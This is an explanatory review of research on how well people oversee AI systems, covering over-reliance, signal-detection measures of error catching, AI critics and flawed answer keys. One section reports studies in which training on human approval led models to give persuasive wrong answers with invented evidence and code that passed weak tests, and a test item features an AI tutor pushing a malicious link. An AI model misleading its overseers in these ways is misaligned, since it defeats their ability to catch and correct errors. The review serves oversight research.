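Even when people could correct many of the model's errors, that potential is hard to use, because a rule has to identify the items on which to trust people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human groups. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the model. One obstacle was that the model could be consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time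 on 39 items that people got right, so a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer.

### Help on the items where the AI is least sure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of helping people on items where the AI is uncertain, since people might be expected to contribute most there. Across the main test set, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of human raters scored 49.9%. The team then showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for the items on which the model was least confident. On the 122 such items in the test set, raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

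| | No help | Two suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = .006) |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = .213) |
| All 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

About two thirds of the overall gain came from items the AI got right, and only that part was statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, raters still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers led people to over-rely on them.

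This result is weaker evidence of harm than the later study's. The correction rate here rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, and the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 13 points. The changes in the two studies may not differ, even though only one is statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between them at 12 points, plus or minus about 14. The safest reading is that the suggestions helped when they were right, and that nobody knows yet whether they helped when they were wrong.

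The uplift figure is harder to interpret because the team allowed raters without help to consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. The "unaided" group may therefore have had some AI help. Most of the gain also disappears under majority voting, where accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Xu and colleagues also tested a method that used sub-questions, with GPT-5-mini assembling the final answer from the responses. It got all 17 deception-detection items wrong. In one item, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a gardening lesson. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten sub-questions about gardening, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Assistance can prevent people from correcting the model even when it doesn't give them a wrong answer to copy.

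### Measuring over-reliance directly

Comparing people with and without AI help shows whether those with help make more mistakes on the questions the model gets wrong, but not whether a particular person would have been right alone. Researchers need to know that to identify over-reliance, so they have to record each person's answer both before and after the AI's advice.

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for measuring reliance on AI, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person's final answer is right, out of those where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the same share for cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. Subtracting the first from 100% gives the rate of over-reliance, and subtracting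 the second gives the rate of under-reliance. Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start because those cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the system, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes.

The rate at which people give in to wrong advice depends heavily on the denominator. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes data from 21 endoscopists who diagnosed lesions in video clips, first alone and then with AI advice. In 540 cases, a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. That is 5% of all decisions and 7% of those on which the doctor started out right. It is 36% of those on which the doctor started out right and the AI was wrong, and this is the only one of the three rates that measures how well people resist bad advice.

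Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because studies count different cases. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that AI misled question-answering teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, though this rate rose above 10% when the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer. The 61% in Xu and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this, because it counts only items that the AI got wrong and includes people who would have been wrong anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no standard measure of reliance. Seven of the studies reported that the interventions they tested improved reliance, five reported that they worsened it, and six reported no clear effect.

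Explanations, a common intervention, can improve a summary score without helping people detect errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, people seem to have followed both right and wrong advice slightly more often, which raises the score when most advice is right.

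### When people and AI together beat both

Campagner and colleagues worked out exactly when complementarity occurs in yes-or-no decisions. Assume first that people never change an answer with which the AI agrees. The AI's advice can then matter only where the two disagree, and the accuracies $A$ (assisted), $M$ (the model's) and $U$ (the person's first answers) are related as follows, with every term a share of all items:

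$$A - M = \text{correct overrides} - \text{mistaken overrides}$$

$$A - U = \text{switches to a right answer} - \text{switches to a wrong answer}$$

People override the AI when they keep their own answer over the AI's, and switch when they adopt the AI's. The combination outperforms both the person and the AI exactly when both lines are positive, so people must be right more often than wrong when they override, and the AI must be right more often than wrong when they switch. If people sometimes abandon an answer they shared with the AI, both lines rise when this corrects an error and fall when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

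Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then decided. In three studies, doctors with AI did better than either doctors or AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors overrode it wrongly more often than correctly. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

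The paper's counts suggest a different explanation. In a study of knee scans, doctors readily corrected the AI but too often ignored it when it was right. Those who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases, and those who started out wrong kept theirs against correct advice in 238 of 284. The other three failures look similar, with doctors keeping at least 84% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them and rejecting at least 59% of the correct advice that would have fixed a mistake.

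People can also achieve complementarity with an AI while correcting its errors less often. The endoscopists scored 77% alone and 80% with an AI that scored 73% by itself, so they met the standard for complementarity, but their correction rate fell from 52% to 42%. The correction rate fell in six of the seven studies, including two of the three that met the standard.

A bare AI verdict on a yes-or-no question is unlikely to raise the correction rate. If the AI is wrong and the doctor is right, the advice can only do harm. If both are wrong, they agree, so the doctor has no new reason to reconsider. The rate can rise only if people sometimes reject an answer they share with the AI, as doctors did in the one study where it rose, which used spinal X-rays. Help meant to improve corrections therefore has to offer something besides a verdict, such as the search results and quotations that Jain and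 colleagues showed their raters.

Knowing how confident the person and the model each are doesn't guarantee that combining their judgments will beat both of them alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered people and models with perfectly calibrated confidence, who are right on 90% of the items they are 90% sure about, for example. They proved that any fixed rule for turning both sides' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations do worse than the less accurate side, unless the rule essentially always follows the same side. Averaging, voting and trusting the more confident side can all fail in this way.

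The reason is that calibration holds on average and can break down once the other side's answer is known. For example, the model may disagree with a person on some of the items the person is 90% sure about, and those items may include all of the person's mistakes. The theorem is about guarantees, so a rule can still work well in a particular setting, but showing that it does requires data on how often each side is right when the other is wrong.

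### The case for copying a better model

If a model is more accurate than its overseers and they can't tell when it is wrong, they will get the most answers right by copying it. In Xu and colleagues' data, people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, while the model was right and people wrong on roughly 28%. Siding with people in every such disagreement would lose about three correct answers for each one gained. Participants in one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments would also have scored higher by always copying the model.

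The theorem by Peng and colleagues partly supports this view. It shows that essentially the only rule that is safe everywhere is to always follow one side, except when the other side is completely certain. That suggests a modest role for overseers, who would overrule only obvious errors. However, the exception requires that this certainty is never misplaced, and Bowman and colleagues' panel was wrong on 19% of the questions where it was as certain as the scoring allowed.

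The argument for copying the model assumes that the aim is to get as many answers right as possible and that all mistakes are equally bad. But an overseer who always copies the model adds nothing and might as well be removed. Raees and Papangelis similarly distinguish relying on a system appropriately from merely complying with it.

Mistakes in oversight are also rarely equally bad. If approving a dangerous plan is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, an overseer should block any plan with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. Suppose a model approves a plan and the overseer thinks the approval is 85% likely to be right. Agreeing with the model would maximise accuracy, but the overseer should block the plan because a 15% chance of danger is above the threshold. The overseer still needs some ability to tell risky approvals from sound ones, because an overseer who gave every approval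 the same 85% would block every plan the model approves.

Independent judgments also matter for training. Shi and colleagues argue that if assisted people reproduce a model's errors, their feedback may reward those errors in the next model. This can still happen when labels are more accurate on average, if the remaining mistakes are the model's own.

Overseers could use a model's answer and still preserve their own by recording a judgment before they see the advice. They would then make a final decision, and someone else would look more closely at disagreements. Shi and colleagues propose testing judgment-first designs on answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence, which routing by confidence can miss.

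## How many known errors people catch

The correction rate applies when people and a model answer the same questions. Other studies test how well people check finished work, such as a program or a report. Researchers give people work containing errors the researchers know about and record the hit rate, the share of those errors that people flag.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Researchers can plant errors in sound work or collect a model's own mistakes that someone has already identified. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did both at OpenAI. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They also gathered ChatGPT code in which an earlier reviewer had found a clear fault.

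The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, but they differed from the mistakes ChatGPT normally makes. The natural bugs were realistic but easier to find, since someone had already caught each of them. Any collection of natural errors has this bias because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Catch rates also vary widely with the material. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 plant bugs in solutions to programming problems and kept the ones that GPT-4 then failed to notice. Human experts flagged 98% of the faulty programs and only 1% of the sound ones. For medicine, the team used answers to exam questions that GPT-4 had got wrong on its own. A clinician flagged 44% of those and 8% of the correct answers. The difference probably comes mainly from how easily the errors can be checked, not from planting, because a programmer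 can prove that a program is faulty with a single test case and a clinician has nothing comparable.

People can also reject flawed work without finding the flaw. For 125 of the flawed medical answers, the team checked whether the clinician's explanation of the flaw matched another expert's, and it did only 34% of the time.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is of little use by itself because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, someone who rejects everything catches every error. Their false-alarm rate would show this, since they would also reject every correct item.

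The share of errors a reviewer catches doesn't show how often it rejects correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The five caught between 99% and 100% of the planted errors. But one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% when it was also given a long account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work.

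Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, combines the two rates. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed items look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags everything beyond some threshold. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

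$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(84\%) \approx 1$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$. A reviewer who flags 84% of the errors and 16% of the sound items has a d′ of about $1 - (-1) = 2$. A reviewer who flags both at the same rate has a d′ of 0 and can't tell errors from sound items.

The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

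$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

A positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to flag things, and a negative value means they flag things readily. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′. For example, the following results all have a d′ of 1.13.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 73% |
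| 50% | 87% |

A study that reported only the right-hand column could make the same reviewer look hopeless or very good.

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of flawed and sound work follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true. It also fails for perfect scores, because $z(100\%)$ is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half an item to each count, but that can change d′ substantially. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a model that spotted every fake had a d′ of 5.50 before the correction and 3.41 after it. Small differences in d′ between reviewers who catch nearly everything therefore mean little.

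### Experts checking an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates for people checking an AI. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They excluded changes that the experts couldn't fairly have been expected to spot, which left 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores the researchers considered correct.

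If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores:

$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) = -0.15 - (-1.28) \approx 1.1$$

This result doesn't depend much on where the researchers drew the line between agreeing and disagreeing. They also found that a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct score 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 under the same assumptions. The clinician in *FindTheFlaws*, with 44% hits and 8% false alarms, had a d′ of about 1.3. That is not meaningfully different, because the false-alarm rate is based on only 62 correct answers.

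The experts caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They missed almost half of the four-point errors, even though those scores were at the wrong end of the scale.

Experts often noticed an error without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This is not necessarily a failure, because the experts had already scored the videos, and someone who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their own score. Dong and colleagues, however, treat it as a gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. The practical danger is that the disagreement goes unrecorded. The researchers know about these detections only because they asked for an agreement rating, and a system that stored only final scores would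 have lost most of them.

The experts probably benefited from having their own scores to compare with the AI's, being able to check the planted errors against the video, and being told by the researchers that the assistant could be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, of the participants who were warned, 93% later reported noticing errors in an AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't, but these figures come from participants' recollections rather than counts of the errors they caught.

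Catching errors in an AI's scores also differs from catching errors in the work being scored. One video on cell division said that DNA replicates during prophase I, but it replicates earlier. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge flagged it.

### What AI critiques added

Two OpenAI experiments, from 2022 and 2024, tested whether AI-written criticism helps people find known errors. The models they used are now several generations old, but later work has borrowed heavily from their designs.

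Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would be hard to detect, and to record what the flaw was. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time by themselves and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. The summary writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid whether reviewers had help (71%) or not (73%).

Assisted reviewers wrote more invalid criticisms as well as more valid ones. Based on the published averages, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which is how often reviewers found fault with summaries that had no flaws. Without that rate, we can't calculate d′ or tell how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from a greater willingness to criticise.

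The same paper introduced a way to compare three abilities within one model: generating an answer, discriminating between flawed and sound answers, and critiquing an answer by stating what is wrong with it. If a model discriminates better than it generates, it can recognise some of its own poor answers. If it critiques better than it generates, people can use its critiques to improve or reject its answers. The gap between discriminating and critiquing matters most to overseers, and it showed no clear sign of closing in larger models.

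McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code and trained a critic, CriticGPT, on bugs that people had planted. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, and so did an ordinary version of ChatGPT when asked for criticism. The team thought this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments, and partly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

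The models also reported many more bugs that didn't exist. Critics that invented more bugs generally caught more real ones too, as would happen if they had a lower threshold for reporting a bug. The team built a search procedure that could adjust this trade-off by making critiques longer or shorter, but did not know which balance would be best for training. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones did better than this trade-off allowed, because they were about as thorough as CriticGPT but invented fewer problems. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than a higher catch rate alone would be.

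The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. Where it flagged a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly low rating. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% figure covers only answers it had flagged. Still, some of OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT clearly contained errors that a human reviewer had missed.

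### When training makes errors harder to catch

The critique experiments gave people better tools to review the same work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* instead kept the people the same and changed the model. The table shows how often people accepted the model's wrong answers before and after it was trained to win human approval.

| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before | After | Change |
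|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Questions about a story, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35% after the model was trained. In programming, it fell from 70% to 52%. Training made the model barely more accurate, but its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Some of its faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator had written for them.

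The overall error rates suggest that these figures reflect worse judgment, and not only a greater willingness to approve answers. On the story questions, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers in one set-up and 48.2% in the other, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up had caused much of the effect. For the story questions, the reward model scored answers during training without access to the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check whether they were. The model in training received stories cut so short that around 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, which left it little to learn except persuasion. The programming experiment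 had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut off.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full stories and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but the older model may also have been part of the cause. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, it learned little, yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

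Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so the table still shows how badly people judge answers from a model that has learned to persuade them. It is unclear how often ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence that it changes how they write. In that study, the training increased user satisfaction but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements more common. The study counted misleading language but did not test how many people recognized it as misleading.

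### Does it matter who made the error?

People may miss an AI's mistakes because the mistakes are hard to see or because people defer to the AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated these explanations in a randomised trial with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and gave the grade they thought it deserved. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from an AI system and others that it came from a human colleague.

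The grade was always wrong, and the error was easy to work out from a list that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers finished an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to this gap, or 22% (p = .003). Since everyone had the same information, the label must have caused the difference. Better tools for finding errors wouldn't fix this, because the teachers already had a list of what the student got right.

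When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference (1.93 points for a colleague, 1.81 for an AI). This estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but when both versions were analysed together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades. Under both labels, teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the grade they saw was too lenient than when it was too harsh.

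Every grade that teachers saw in the trial by Goulas and colleagues was wrong, so the trial could not measure the false-alarm rate, or how often teachers change a correct grade. Teachers who defer more to an AI might also change fewer correct grades, but the trial could not detect that benefit. Goulas and colleagues would have needed a group that saw correct grades to weigh it against the errors that teachers miss.

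### AI reviewers and journal reviewers

Planted errors can be used to compare AI reviewers with people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI set-ups, including two commercial review tools. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors, while the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All 11 together caught 93, so different systems often missed different errors.

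All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left anything out, but no sentence in the paper is wrong.

The score of 71 partly reflects how hard Litvak made the test. Models caught nearly everything in the first version, so he replaced the basic errors with subtler ones. He also didn't check for false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and Reviewer3 made 125, and systems that commented more generally caught more errors. Some of the extra comments probably identify real problems in the original papers, but nobody knows how many. The systems date from the first half of 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

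Medical journals ran similar tests on people decades ago. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) sent reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the reviewers mentioned two on average. Sara Schroter and colleagues later sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

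The journal reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, about the same share as the weakest system in Litvak's test. This comparison is weak because the papers and errors were different, and because the reviewers were doing an ordinary review, in which someone who has found two serious flaws may see no reason to look for a third. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same papers and instructions, and check all their comments for false alarms.

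### Why people miss rare errors

Most of these tests contain far more errors than an overseer of a good model would see. About a quarter of the scores in the EduPanel analysis were flawed, as were 72% of the medical answers in *FindTheFlaws* and all of the grades in the teacher trial. This matters because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

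People who rarely find a target give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that false alarms fell along with hits, which suggests that much of the effect is a change in this threshold and not a loss of sensitivity (d′).

Raising the threshold when errors are rarer is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. Consider a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to be right as often as possible. If half of the items contain errors, the reviewer catches 84% of them at the best threshold. If 20% do, the reviewer catches 62%, and if 5% do, only 32%. The reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad is the same in all three cases. But missing an error is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so an overseer should use a lower threshold and flag more items.

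False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when the AI makes fewer errors. In the EduPanel experiment, overseers flagged 44% of the AI's wrong scores and 10% of its correct ones, so about 59% of their flags pointed to a real error. If only 5% of the AI's scores had been wrong, the same rates would have given 19%. An overseer whose flags are wrong four times out of five will be tempted to flag less.

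Expectations may have a similar effect. Partway through the medical work for *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and the clinician's own answers matched the official ones more often. But the other nine clinicians hardly changed as a group.

The prevalence effect makes changes from one model to the next hard to interpret. In an invented example, a new model makes a quarter as many errors as the old one, and the share the overseer catches falls from 60% to 20%.

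| Per 100 items | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 5 |
| Caught | 12 | 1 |
| Missed | 8 | 4 |

The number of missed errors per 100 items halves, entirely because the new model makes fewer errors. The overseer now catches a smaller share of them. If the overseer had still caught 60%, only 2 errors per 100 items would have been missed. But if people use the new model for four times as much work, the total number of missed errors doubles.

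We can't tell from the hit rate alone why the overseer catches fewer errors. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, d′ fell from 1.9 to 0.8 and the overseer has become worse at telling good work from bad. If it dropped to about 0.3%, d′ hasn't changed and the overseer has only become more reluctant to flag things, which a lower threshold for flagging could fix. Or the new model may have stopped making obvious errors, leaving only subtle ones. The overseer may then be as skilled as before but have a harder job.

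Airports address part of this problem with threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag it, and the system then reveals that the threat was fake and records the result. This lets managers measure the hit rate under normal working conditions, when real bombs are too rare to use. Because the pictures come from a known library, managers can also keep the difficulty constant. With the fake threats added, screeners also see threats more often, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

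In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe used the same idea in breast cancer screening. Over nine months they added 50 cases of cancer and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's ordinary workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later viewed the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. A test of AI oversight that plants errors at a high rate could similarly overstate how many errors people catch in everyday work.

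Overseers of AI systems could run such tests by adding a few known errors to the outputs they review each day. The errors would have to be rare to keep conditions normal, so it could take months to collect enough for a reliable hit rate. Someone would also have to remove each error afterwards, since a planted bug that the reviewer misses becomes a real bug once the code is in use.

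## Where the correct answers come from

Researchers need to know the correct answers before they can measure anyone's accuracy. When they plant errors, they know where those errors are. For everything else, they need an answer key, which usually comes from experts. That becomes a problem once a model knows more than the experts do, because an answer that differs from the key may then be the better one.

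### Five kinds of answer key

| Source of the key | Does it work once the model outdoes the experts? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | No | Counts the model as wrong when it knows better |
| Running code against tests | Partly | Faulty programs can pass every test |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one |
| Events that later resolve | Yes | Slow, and needs many cases |
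| Information withheld from the judge | Yes, where the information settles the answer | The judge lacks facts, not reasoning ability |

Expert opinion is the only source of correct answers for much of what overseers judge, such as legal advice or research proposals. It is also expensive. According to Recchia and colleagues, the cost of labelling individual errors is why most oversight studies record only whether a judge accepted or rejected a solution. Asking several experts removes careless slips, but not a mistake they all learned from the same source.

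Tests work on code that no expert could have written, because running a program doesn't require understanding it. If the test is right, failing it shows that the program is faulty, but passing it is weaker evidence that the program is correct. In the RLHF experiment described earlier, some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Physics has a similar problem, since a bad derivation can end in the right number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics research, therefore doesn't treat numerical agreement alone as proof that an argument is valid.

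Some answers are easy to check even though nobody knows them in advance. For example, anyone can confirm a claimed factorisation of a huge number by multiplying the factors. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because proposed solutions can be checked fairly clearly. Researchers could show proposed solutions to overseers and compare the overseers' verdicts with the results of the checks.

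Later events can show whether a prediction was right without any expert, as when a drug passes or fails its trial, but by then the developer may have replaced the model. One outcome is also weak evidence about a single judgment, because events with a well-founded 70% forecast still fail to happen three times in ten. If an overseer blocks a plan that looks dangerous, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, so the answer key covers only the plans that overseers approved.

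The answer key in the hidden-story debates stays reliable however capable the debaters become. But Recchia and colleagues warn that success on tasks made hard by withholding information may not carry over to more complex tasks.

### What a faulty key does to the gap

Suppose a key for yes-or-no items is wrong on a share $e$ of them, and that its errors have nothing to do with the judge's. A judge with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the key either by being right where the key is right or by being wrong where the key is wrong:

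$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $e = 5\%$, a judge who is right 99% of the time scores 94.1%, and a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The gap between them shrinks from 9 points to 8.1. Random errors in the key shrink every gap by the same factor, $1 - 2e$, and don't change who is ahead as long as the key is right more than half the time.

Errors in the key distort the correction rate much more. In this example, the key marks the 99% judge, say a model, as wrong on 5.9% of items. The model is actually wrong on 0.95% of items, and the key is wrong on the other 4.95%, so about 84% of the model's recorded mistakes are correct answers. If overseers with 90% accuracy corrected half of the model's real mistakes, their measured correction rate would be about 16%. The problem grows as models improve, because real mistakes become rarer while the key's error rate stays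 the same.

Keys written by people often repeat human mistakes, and this can reverse the result. Let $G$ be the true gap on all items and $G_e$ the true gap on the items where the key is wrong. On those items the scoring is upside down, so

$$\text{measured gap} = G - 2e\,G_e$$

If the key's errors are random, $G_e$ equals $G$ and the gap shrinks as before. Suppose instead that the key is wrong on 5% of items, and that on all of them the overseers make the same mistake as the key while the model is right. $G_e$ is then 100 points, and a true gap of 9 points is measured as $9 - 10 = -1$. Against the key, the overseers score 95% and the model 94%, even though the model makes a tenth as many mistakes.

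An influential 1996 mathematics paper asserted that a particular object could not exist. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI has since found it, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. An answer key based on the published literature would have marked the AI's answer wrong and given credit to anyone who trusted the paper.

The bias reverses if the people who write the key rely on the model. If the key repeats all of the 99% model's mistakes and has no others, the model scores 100%, and overseers who answered those items correctly are marked wrong. The measured gap rises from 9 points to 11. The correction rate can't be calculated, because the key marks none of the model's answers as wrong.

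### When the model corrects the key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Physicists supplied the problems and their own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers were numbers that nobody could plausibly guess. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

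The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. After a closer look and discussion with the physicists, it found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the physicists corrected these errors, all of those answers were right. Each faulty solution would have lowered Astra's score by 2 percentage points.

Rechecking the answer key only where a model disagrees with it can raise that model's score but never lower it. On yes-or-no items this would be a serious bias, because a wrong answer will often match a wrong key. It matters less here because two people who make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will hardly ever arrive at the same wrong number, so agreement is good evidence that both are right. The exception is a mistake with a common source, such as a faulty published formula. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools on their problems, which makes their solutions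 less independent of the agents under test.

If researchers comparing people with a model rechecked the answer key only where the model disagreed with it, they could miss errors in the key that counted only against people. A fairer procedure would recheck every item where either people or the model disagreed with the key, plus a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

Other faults were in the questions. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the grading now accepts any convention the agents used. The problem Astra failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The writer of such a problem can start from the equation, which the solver doesn't have. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question. An answer key can therefore record exactly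 what the question's writer intended and still be a doubtful guide to which answers are correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. There was no answer key, because nobody had known the answers. The next day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes as normal for frontier mathematics. Three withdrawals in 722 is 0.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because it leaves out any errors that nobody had found by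 then.

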